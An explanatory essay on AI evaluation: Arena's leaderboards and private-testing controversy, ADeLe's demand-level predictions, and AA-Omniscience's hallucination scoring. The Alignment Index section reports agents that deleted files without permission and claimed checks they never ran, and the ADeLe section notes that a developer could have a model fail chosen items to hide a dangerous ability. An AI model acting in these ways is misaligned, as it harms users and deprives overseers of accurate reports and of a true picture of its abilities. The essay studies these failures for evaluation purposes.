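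To find out how much that helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with a language model as the judge. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against another small model, while the 70% version won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%.

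Arena replied that its testing policy was public and that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the 112% gain doesn't show what would happen with Arena's human voters. Arena also objected to simulations in the paper that treated the differences between variants as luck, since picking the best of several different models is an ordinary part of development.

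These points about the size of the effects are fair. The 112% figure is not a gain in Arena rating, and a large model that has already learned from many user conversations would probably gain less from this data than a small one. The reply is weaker on fairness. A rule that lets everyone test 27 variants mainly helps companies that can afford to build that many, and readers of the leaderboard could not see how many variants a company had tested to get its score.

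### What Arena changed

Arena's current policy addresses what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will publish and make it publicly available within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck.

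Model names have also become more exact. In December 2025, the company renamed grok-4-fast to grok-4-fast-chat to show which variant it had tested, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). Arena now lists the models it retires, typically gives public models equal chances of appearing, and reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models.

Singh and colleagues had also asked for a limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores. Arena did not adopt either for unreleased models. Developers may still test multiple variants anonymously, "subject to our system's constraints", and may withdraw them. Arena gives developers the results privately and shares conversations from the tests to help them improve their models. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it publishes the score whatever the result. The new rules therefore prevent a repeat of the Llama 4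 mix-up but leave most of the advantage of private testing in place.

Arena has published its ranking software and a fraction of its data, and argues that this is enough for anyone to audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can use these to confirm that the software computes ratings correctly, but they cannot recompute the full ranking or count how many private variants a company tried.

### Agents and the Alignment Index

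Votes on two short answers are a poor way to judge an agent that works on a spreadsheet for half an hour. In June 2026 Arena started a leaderboard for agents that doesn't use paired votes. The site randomly assigns a model to each session in which a user gives an agent a job, then compares each model's average result with the average across all models (Arena, 2026). Because assignment is random, a model can't score well merely because users choose it for easy jobs.

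The first version measured results with five signals:

- whether the user finally clicked to approve or disapprove of the work
- whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to fix a mistake
- how many steps the agent needed to recover from a failed command
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist

In one week the site handled 160,480 tasks of this kind, of which 17.5% were code writing. The signals capture parts of reliability that a vote between two answers misses, especially recovery from errors, but they depend on how Arena defines them. When Arena changed how it measures a model's use of the command line in autumn 2026, the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) noted that many models had shifted. A user may also approve of a finished report without noticing that the agent skipped a step.

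Arena added an Alignment Index on 8 October 2026 to look for such failures. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. The index covers three kinds of failure, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report: an agent may take actions the user did not ask for, attribute a statement or fact to the wrong source, or claim to have finished work it did not do. Arena's (2026) examples include agents that deleted files without permission and agents that claimed to have made checks they never performed.

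The highest-scoring models at launch included GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, which was sixth. OpenAI had several models near the top, and Claude Fable was ninth. Newer generations generally did better than older ones. The order differs from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, where Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points and Claude Opus 5.5 was second. The comparison is loose because the two tables cover different dates and partly different models, but it suggests that the best coding agent is not necessarily the most honest about its work.

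Agent sessions suit this kind of check because they leave a record of commands and results. If an agent reports that all tests passed, a reviewer can look for the command that ran them. But the reviewers are AI judges, and when failures are rare, even a low error rate can make many of their flags wrong. Each model had about 3,300 sessions on average. Suppose a model fails in 1% of them, or 33 sessions, and the judges catch all of these but also wrongly flag 1% of the good sessions. They would flag about 66 sessions, half of them wrongly.

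Judges may also favour some models. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), Arena updated the index on 17 November to catch less obvious failures, using independent judges from several AI companies, reviewing more of each session and applying clearer criteria for failure. The rankings stayed broadly the same, which suggests that the original order did not depend heavily on one judge's preferences. This is weaker evidence about the failure rates, since judges from different companies can miss the same failures.

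### Asking five times

Unlike Arena's other leaderboards, its newest test gives each model the same request more than once. On 3 December 2026, Arena published a preview of a safety leaderboard for agents built on 15 open-weight models. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), another Chinese news report, says that Arena took 735 dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Each model received every request five times in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and other models judged whether it had helped.

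On average the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once in five attempts on 28.8% of requests. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, in 3.6% of runs. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once on 68.3% of requests.

The two MiniMax figures together show that the model's failures are concentrated on certain requests. If it had an independent 44.2% chance of complying on every attempt at every request, it would have complied at least once in five attempts with about 95% of requests. The real figure is much lower, so the model must refuse some requests consistently and comply with others repeatedly. A developer can look for what the second group has in common, as with the steady model in the earlier example.

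Agents that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. This doesn't prove that requiring a model to reply first would make it safer, because a model that is already going to refuse has no need to use a tool. The preview also left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and no user pressed the agents with follow-up messages.

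### Who pays for the ranking

Arena is free for voters. It earns money from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on the community's feedback. Annualized revenue, the yearly total if sales continue at the current rate, passed $30 million within four months and reached $100 million by June 2026. The chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and have not committed to recurring payments (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October 2026, investors invested $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

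Arena has a commercial reason to stay neutral because it sells credibility. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, an analysis for investors, notes that the paid service and the public leaderboard use the same voting system. If customers suspected that a rival could buy a higher rank, the results would be worth less to all of them. Arena also has many competing customers, and each has a reason to watch for favours to the others. With $100 million in revenue, Arena can pay people to do the maintenance work that HELM could not sustain.

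This argument is convincing about crude favouritism, such as raising a customer's score, but less so about rules that suit all the paying customers. Sacra observes that Arena's growth depends on how actively AI companies test and release models. Arena therefore has a commercial reason to keep allowing the generous private testing that Singh and colleagues objected to. No customer would complain about it, and the public can't see it. Sacra's *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity* adds that developers have a growing incentive to tune their models for Arena's voters, which could make the ranking a poorer guide to performance in ordinary work.

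Some of Arena's investors have also invested in companies whose models it tests. HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as leading the October round. Lightspeed is also a major investor in Anthropic, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. Another backer, a16z, led the first funding round of Thinking Machines, whose model came first in the safety preview. There is no evidence that these ties changed a score, and the investors' stakes in rival companies partly offset one another. But Arena described itself in its funding announcement as the neutral third party that the world needs, and under the standards for independent evaluators discussed later, a tester should not depend on the companies it tests.

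A competing site could act as a check on Arena if it collected enough votes to reveal a skewed ranking. Yupp, which raised $33 million and gave users credits for comparing models' answers, was one candidate, but it has closed.

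## ADeLe: predicting success from what a task demands

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) predicts whether a model will succeed on a single item by comparing what the item requires with what the model can do. Arena ratings and HELM scores summarise how a model did on prompts it has already answered, and an average is a poor way to predict success on a new task. If a model scores 80% on a mathematics benchmark, that average gives the same 80% forecast whether the next problem is trivial or very hard.

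Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced the method in a March 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published the final version on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The lead author, Lexin Zhou, also led the 2024 study of models that improved on hard tasks but became less reliable on simple ones.

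### Rating an item

A demand level measures, on a fixed scale, how much of a given ability an item requires. ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is (atypicality) and how long a competent person would need for it (volume).

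Volume has its own scale because a test-writer can make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Suppose an item consists of ten additions and all ten must be right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time solves the whole item only 60% of the time. Unguessability, a separate figure, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

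Each scale has a written rubric that describes the levels from 0 to 5+, with three example items per level. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads the rubric and the item to be rated, reasons step by step and gives the item a whole-number score. A puzzle about which categories overlap might get 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. A question about where Sally will look for her marble, which someone moved while she was away, might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

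Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean the same on every scale, so they tied the levels to how many people could solve an item. An item belongs at level l if a random group of 10^l people would include someone who can solve it at least 95% of the time, and a group a tenth of that size would not. If a share p of people can solve the item, the condition is

1 − (1 − p)^(10^l) ≥ 0.95

which requires p to be at least about 3/10^l. A level-2 item is therefore one that at least 3 people in 100 can solve, and a level-4 item one that at least 3 in 10,000 can. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. They used this as a rule of thumb when writing the rubrics and did not test the items on people.

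### Reading an ability from a curve

To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues run the model on the whole collection of items and then take four steps:

1. For each level l from 1 to 5, keep the items that have level l on this scale and no more than l on any other.
2. Work out the share of these items that the model solved at each level.
3. Fit a falling logistic curve to these shares, together with an added point of zero success at an imaginary level 20.
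4. Read off the level at which the curve passes 50%. This is the model's ability.

The first step removes items that the model may have failed for a reason other than lacking the ability being measured. For example, failing a physics question that needs little physics but very advanced mathematics is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge of physics.

If x is the demand level, a the 50% point and k the steepness, the curve is

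P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − a)))

The ability is calculated as the area under this curve from level 0 upward, which equals (1/k) × ln(1 + e^(ka)). For a capable model, the area is almost the same as a. For example, it is 4.02 when k = 1 and a = 4. For a very weak model with k = 1 and a = 0, it is 0.69. The ability can't be negative because the curve never drops below zero.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, based on 3,785 items. This means it is expected to solve about half the items at level 4.3, a larger share at level 3 and a smaller share at level 5. Its average accuracy on those 3,785 items was 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 items would lower the average below 40%, but wouldn't change the share solved at each level or the model's ability.

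ADeLe determines an item's difficulty from its text, so a model's ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Item response theory estimates difficulty from many models' answers, so its estimates can shift when new models are added.

### A worked example

A model's abilities on all the scales form its ability profile. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison using a model with four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The last column below gives the chance of success if only that row's ability mattered, assuming k = 1 for every curve.

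| Ability | Model's level | Item's demand | Difference | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

The model will probably fail the item because its second ability falls short of the demand. Its other abilities are high enough, but the surplus in the third doesn't help if the item really needs the second. Increasing the second ability from 2 to 4 would raise its chance of meeting the demand to 50%, and increasing it to 6 would raise that chance to 88%. A user could instead lower the demand, for instance by supplying a formula that the model would otherwise have to derive. An ability equal to the demand gives only even odds, so anyone who needs reliable results needs a model whose abilities are well above the demands.

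How to combine the four chances into one is less obvious. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of average. The geometric mean of the four chances above is 52%, which is much too high if the second ability is indispensable. A formula of this kind ranked the real items fairly well by chance of success, but its probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average.

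For their main predictions, they therefore trained a separate program, called an assessor, for each model. The assessor uses an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the probability that the model will succeed. It is a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, and it learns from the model's record of right and wrong answers. Training and testing one assessor took about four seconds on a laptop processor.

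### The items and the human check

The collection has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The items include law-school admission questions, medical calculations, chemistry and olympiad mathematics. GPT-4o gave each item 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on the items: six from OpenAI, five Llama models from Meta and four small reasoning models from DeepSeek. Among the OpenAI models, Babbage-002 solved 10% of the items and o1 solved 84%.

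GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers. The researchers dropped the roughly 12% of items on which the two graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answer, and a manual check of 100 of the remaining grades found 98 correct. The filter removes noise but also some of the ambiguous questions that users ask in practice, so success may be harder to predict outside the collection.

Five of the researchers checked the ratings by rating 900 items themselves, 50 for each scale. Three people rated each item, and the researchers then met to settle large disagreements. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones.

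| | Average over 18 scales | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people, before discussion | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Between the people's consensus and GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o agreed with the consensus about as well as the people had agreed with one another. By convention, 0.7 counts as good agreement, but this is lenient because random ratings are a very weak standard of comparison. On a six-level scale, even a value of 0.86 allows a typical gap of around one level.

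### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The same ratings can describe a benchmark before anyone tests a model on it. Zhou and colleagues used them to check the 20 benchmarks for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if it covers only a narrow range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure, and it lacks specificity if it also depends heavily on other abilities. Many of the benchmarks had at least one fault.

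A set of civil service exam questions, for instance, is supposed to measure logical reasoning but makes considerable demands on almost every other scale too, so a model might fail it through poor comprehension or missing knowledge. Several tests of reasoning about time have items so similar in difficulty that they can't show how far a model's ability extends. Hardly any of the benchmarks demand much spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

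These demand profiles also bear on a dispute about whether language models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easy half of the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard half. The *Nature* supplement puts most of the easy half's reasoning demands around level 3 and most of the hard half's at level 4. When the curve is steep, a small difference in demand can produce a large difference in score. For example, a model with an ability of 3.25 and k = 2 would solve 62% of items at level 3 and 18% at level 4.

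On this view, researchers who disagreed about whether models can reason were often testing different levels. MATH-500, a common source of claims that models can reason, mostly requires levels 2 and 3. Some claims to the contrary come from tests that also got harder in other ways. For example, RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one version that asks for a number and one that asks for a proof. The RIMO paper attributes the lower scores on proofs to weak mathematical reasoning, but the proof version also demands much more skill in written expression.

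This convincingly explains why the scores differ. It doesn't settle the deeper disagreement about whether models reason or match patterns from their training, because a demand level measures how hard an item is, not how a model arrived at its answer. A sceptic can accept every rating and still deny that a high score comes from reasoning. The atypicality scale was meant to help with this, but it only estimates how familiar an item is likely to be.

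### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Within each model family, abilities on the knowledge scales rose mainly with size, and small models trained to imitate a larger one scored much lower than it on these scales. The gains shrank as models got larger. In the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly ahead of the second largest on most scales.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on the logical and quantitative scales, as expected. They also did better at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds, even one with only 7 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues were surprised by the result on understanding other minds and advise caution, since only about 300 items measured that ability.

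The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because most of the other models were also instructed to reason step by step. The two groups differed in training and in how long they could reason. Reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, and the others only 2,000. Some of the gain may come from this higher limit, particularly on long problems.

### How good the predictions were

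Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two others that work directly from an item's text. One is a random forest that uses an average of numerical codes for the words in the question. The other is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that they trained further to predict another model's success. This training took about 300 GPU hours.

They tested each assessor on familiar benchmarks, where it had trained on other items from the same tasks; on new tasks, where they held whole tasks out of its training; and on new benchmarks, where they held out whole benchmarks. Each cell below gives discrimination (0.5 is chance), then calibration error (lower is better). The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

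| Assessor works from | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| Text, with trained Llama | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |
| Text, with word codes | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |

On familiar benchmarks, the trained Llama discriminates as well as the assessor that uses demand levels, though its probabilities are less accurate. The advantage of demand levels grows as the items become less familiar. The assessor with word codes does worse than chance on new benchmarks, probably because it learned to associate certain vocabulary with success in its training benchmarks, and that association didn't hold in the new ones. Predicting a model's average accuracy for every item would give a discrimination of exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

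With a discrimination of 0.747, the assessor ranks an item the model will solve above one it won't about three times in four. That is good enough to help decide which of a thousand tasks to check first, but not to skip the checking. The low calibration error is more useful for forecasting results across a batch, such as how many of the thousand tasks the model will probably solve.

Microsoft's researchers helped develop the method, and the company's summary, *ADeLe*, reports a higher figure of about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, including on unfamiliar tasks. This figure probably comes from GPT-4o's discrimination of 0.882 on familiar benchmarks, which is not the percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o's discrimination was lower on new tasks (0.852) and new benchmarks (0.826).

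The results for reasoning models are weaker. On new benchmarks, o1's assessor had a discrimination of 0.710, barely above the trained Llama's 0.704, although its calibration was much better. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of items hard enough to make these models fail. That is plausible, since an assessor can't learn to predict failure from a model that rarely fails, but confirming it would require harder items.

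A simpler method also predicts success on new benchmarks almost as well as the 18 scales. In the *Nature* supplement, GPT-4o rated each item's difficulty from 1 to 5 in answer to a single question, with no rubric. Predictions from these ratings had a discrimination of 0.729 on familiar benchmarks, far below that of the 18 scales. On new benchmarks they had 0.699, less than 0.05 below the scales, and for the largest DeepSeek model they did slightly better than the scales, at 0.710 to 0.703. An assessor that used only five of the scales and unguessability scored 0.742 on new benchmarks, almost as high as the full set. Most of the 18 scales therefore add little to predictions about new benchmarks. They are mainly valuable for explaining failures, which a single difficulty rating can't do.

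### Whether to trust the machine's ratings

GPT-4o rated the items, helped grade the answers and was also one of the models under test. It may simply have given high ratings to items it finds hard itself. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, and the assessors' discrimination on familiar benchmarks hardly changed, at 0.835. GPT-4o was still the most predictable of the 15 models. With a much smaller Llama model as the rater, discrimination fell to 0.803. These results make it unlikely that the predictions depend on a quirk of GPT-4o.

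They also checked whether GPT-4o tended to fail the items on which its ratings differed from the human consensus. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, which they read as little or no connection. However, with 50 items per scale and no connection, about 17 of the 18 correlations should fall between −0.28 and 0.28. Five lie outside that range, some positive and some negative, so GPT-4o's rating mistakes may be related to its own weaknesses on a few scales.

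Another test shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, which shouldn't affect what a question demands. The new ratings agreed closely with the old ones, at 0.92 on the same index, although agreement was only 0.74 for everyday knowledge.

Some individual ratings are plainly wrong. Human raters gave a question about the results of fertilization level 0 for knowledge of applied sciences, presumably because it belongs to biology, but GPT-4o gave it level 4. Such an error has little effect on an average over thousands of items, but it could ruin the prediction for a single item that a user cares about.

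The human check is also weakest on the hardest items, whose ratings matter most for advanced models. The raters were co-authors who knew the rubrics well, and they acknowledged that some of these items were beyond their expertise. A stronger test would use independent specialists in each field. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a dishonest developer could use the public rubrics to choose which items its model should fail, producing a believable profile that hides a dangerous ability.

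### Whether human-style abilities suit AI

The scales draw on human psychology, research on animal cognition and earlier work on AI. A person who can solve hard logic problems can nearly always solve easy ones, but this is less consistently true of AI systems, and the categories used to group human abilities may not fit theirs.

The evidence is mostly favourable. Across items where a given scale was the highest or joint highest demand, success fell as demand rose for 17 of the 18 scales, and the correlation was stronger than −0.25 for 14. Spatial reasoning was the exception, perhaps because so few items required it. But the scales that best predicted success differed between model families, so no short list of abilities seems to predict success equally well for every model.

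A more serious problem is that an item's level can't always mean what the rule for setting levels says. One item in the supplement describes a celebrity who will attract more gossip whether or not she responds to rumours, and asks which of four conclusions must follow. Both the human raters and GPT-4o put it at level 5 for understanding other minds, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. Under the rule, an item at exactly level 5 would be too hard for more than 99.9% of people, but a quarter of people would get this one right by guessing alone.

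*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly overlapping team, addresses this gap between the levels and real people. It takes human results on tests, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS, and uses a language model to estimate how the whole world's population would do on each question. It then calculates how fast success falls from one level to the next on each scale.

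The original rule assumes that the number of people who can solve an item falls tenfold per level. If it falls only threefold on some scale, then items four levels apart differ by a factor of 81 in how many people can solve them, instead of 10,000. An ability of 4 on that scale can then mean something very different from a 4 on another. After putting the scales on a common footing, Romero and colleagues found that AI models were further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. The weakest part of the method is the language model's estimate of how the world's population would perform. They could check it only against groups for which they had real results, where the best version had low errors.

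### Newer models

The newest of the 15 models, the four from DeepSeek, date from January 2025, so the ability profiles are out of date. Microsoft mentions gains by the later GPT-5 but doesn't give its profile. The findings about the benchmarks studied still hold, because they don't depend on which models were tested.

The scales have no upper limit, but the collection of items is close to saturation, so making new profiles takes more than rerunning the test. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models comparable to GPT-4 scored below 75%, and o1 already reached 84% at its low reasoning setting. If a current model solves 90% of the items at every level from 1 to 5, the data contain no level at which it usually fails, and its 50% point depends on the shape of the curve and on the imaginary point at level 20. Some published abilities are already above 5, beyond the levels with items.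 Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the items at 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+, which would need many new, harder items.

The collection also leaves out much of what people now use AI for, such as long agent tasks, because it contains only text questions with one right answer. It doesn't measure consistency either, because each model answered each item only once.

### Other uses, and a map made by experts

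*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), a study from Thomson Reuters, used the ratings to test models on fewer items. It grouped items with similar demands on 16 of the scales and picked representatives of each group. With 0.25% of the items in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, it predicted models' full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. Earlier methods also predicted full scores from a small share of the items, but they first needed results from many other models on every item. Rating the items instead reduced the preparation required by a factor of 18 and works for a benchmark on which no model has been tested. An error of 3 points is acceptable for tracking a model during development but too large to separate models with similar scores.

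*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the 18 ratings in research on propensities, which are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways rather than its abilities. On the project website, *ADeLe v1.0*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites outsiders to run new models, rate more benchmarks and send in the results. For models that are expensive to run, a reduced set of 6,179 items gives nearly the same profiles.

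The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, relied on expert judgement for its AI Capability Indicators, published in a trial version in June 2025. Experts weighed the available evidence and placed AI on nine five-level scales, with the top level corresponding to full human ability. They put the AI of late 2024 at level 3 for language and level 2 for problem solving. Expert judgement can cover areas where good tests are scarce, and the OECD's scales include vision and robotics, which ADeLe leaves out. But the scales describe the state of the art as a whole, so they can help a government plan for changes in education or work but can't help a user predict whether a particular model will solve a particular problem. Epoch AI's capability index, discussed later, rates individual models, but with a single score for each. ADeLe can show which ability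 a model lacks for a given task, provided that someone has run the model on items hard enough to find its limits.

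## AA-Omniscience: what models know and when they should not answer

AA-Omniscience tests how many facts a language model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't. ADeLe, like most benchmarks, records only whether a model solved an item, so declining to answer counts the same as giving a wrong answer. For users, a wrong answer can be much worse. If an AI assistant declines to supply a precedent, a lawyer can look one up, but a lawyer who receives an invented precedent may put it in a court filing. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations that AI had made up, compared with about 200 a year earlier.

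### Writing and grading the questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original set of 6,000 questions, which covers 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

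An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 turned facts from sources such as official documentation into questions with one short answer, usually a name, number or date. It then revised or dropped questions that were ambiguous or depended too much on one source. For example, many cases address "remoteness of damage in contract law", so the system narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about when someone last modified the documentation for Python 3.13 because that tests knowledge of a document rather than of programming. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard enough.

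A model under test has no search engine, documents or other tools. It is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Another language model compares the reply with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. For example, one question is about the heating value of a type of coal coke, and its reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton.

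| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| "I'm not certain" | Not attempted |

The grading can be strict. If the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, the reply "1.5" counts as incorrect. The first grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the other models Jackson and colleagues tried. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and also changed the graders of two other tests. These changes moved most models' scores on the company's overall Intelligence Index by less than a point.

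The company published 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has only 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the company removed the 600 public questions and those that had become too easy, corrected others, added new ones and released a new public sample. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 at launch. This shows that the sample is representative, so a later gap between a model's public and private scores would be a sign of contamination.

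### Subtracting for wrong answers

The benchmark's main score, now called the Net Score, was originally the Omniscience Index:

Index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Abstentions and partially correct answers count towards the total but neither add nor subtract points. The index runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is right.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one guesses wrongly every time and the other abstains.

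| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 |
| Abstaining model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |

The two models have the same accuracy, but the abstaining model scores 40 points higher on the index. If ten of the guesses had been correct, the guessing model would have had higher accuracy, 70% to 60%, but still a lower index score, 40 to 60.

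A model gains one point for a correct answer and loses one for a wrong answer. If it is right with probability p, its expected gain from answering is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 50%. To get the highest index, a model should therefore answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, provided its confidence is well calibrated.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. It is 100% for the guessing model and 0% for the abstaining one. The rate is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which is 40% for the guessing model.

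### The case against accuracy alone

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements by a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) argues that hallucinations persist because most benchmarks reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

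Developers could use later training to teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. But when a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers will get about one right, so it scores higher than a model that admits ignorance every time. The AA-Omniscience index would give the guesser about −99 and the other model 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

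They propose changing the scoring of these established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected gain from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience. Thresholds of 75% and 90% give penalties of 3 and 9.

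The instructions in AA-Omniscience don't state the penalty. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure will score lower than one that happens to answer when it is 50% sure, although the more cautious model might suit many users better. Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the confidence threshold in the instructions removes this problem, because one well-calibrated model could then be best at every threshold.

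The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare the results. Developers faced much the same accuracy-based leaderboards in 2025, yet their models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience ranged from 26% to more than 80%. Benchmarks probably add to the pressure to guess, but other training choices must also matter a great deal.

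A penalty also helps only if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. A developer could use such disagreement as a warning sign. In ten trials, the same model counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. If it was confident in those counts, even a large penalty would not have stopped it from answering.

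Penalties for wrong answers are also probably not right for every benchmark. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, whereas Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that in coding, attempts that might fail are still useful. The right penalty depends on how easily the user can detect a failure. A failed repair does little harm if the project's tests catch it, but a repair that passes weak tests and breaks something else can be worse than none.

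Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" is crude. It treats a harmless error the same as a dangerous one, and it doesn't suit a biography with forty correct statements and two false ones. They also note that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a search may find nothing conclusive.

### The first results

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A program that abstained from every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. The table below covers four of the 36 models. Its last three columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates. The last column excludes partially correct answers.

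| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Index | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 42% |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but was wrong on nearly half of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the 36 models, but when it answered, it was wrong more often than right. It abstained much more often than GPT-5, yet the answers it gave were no more likely to be correct.

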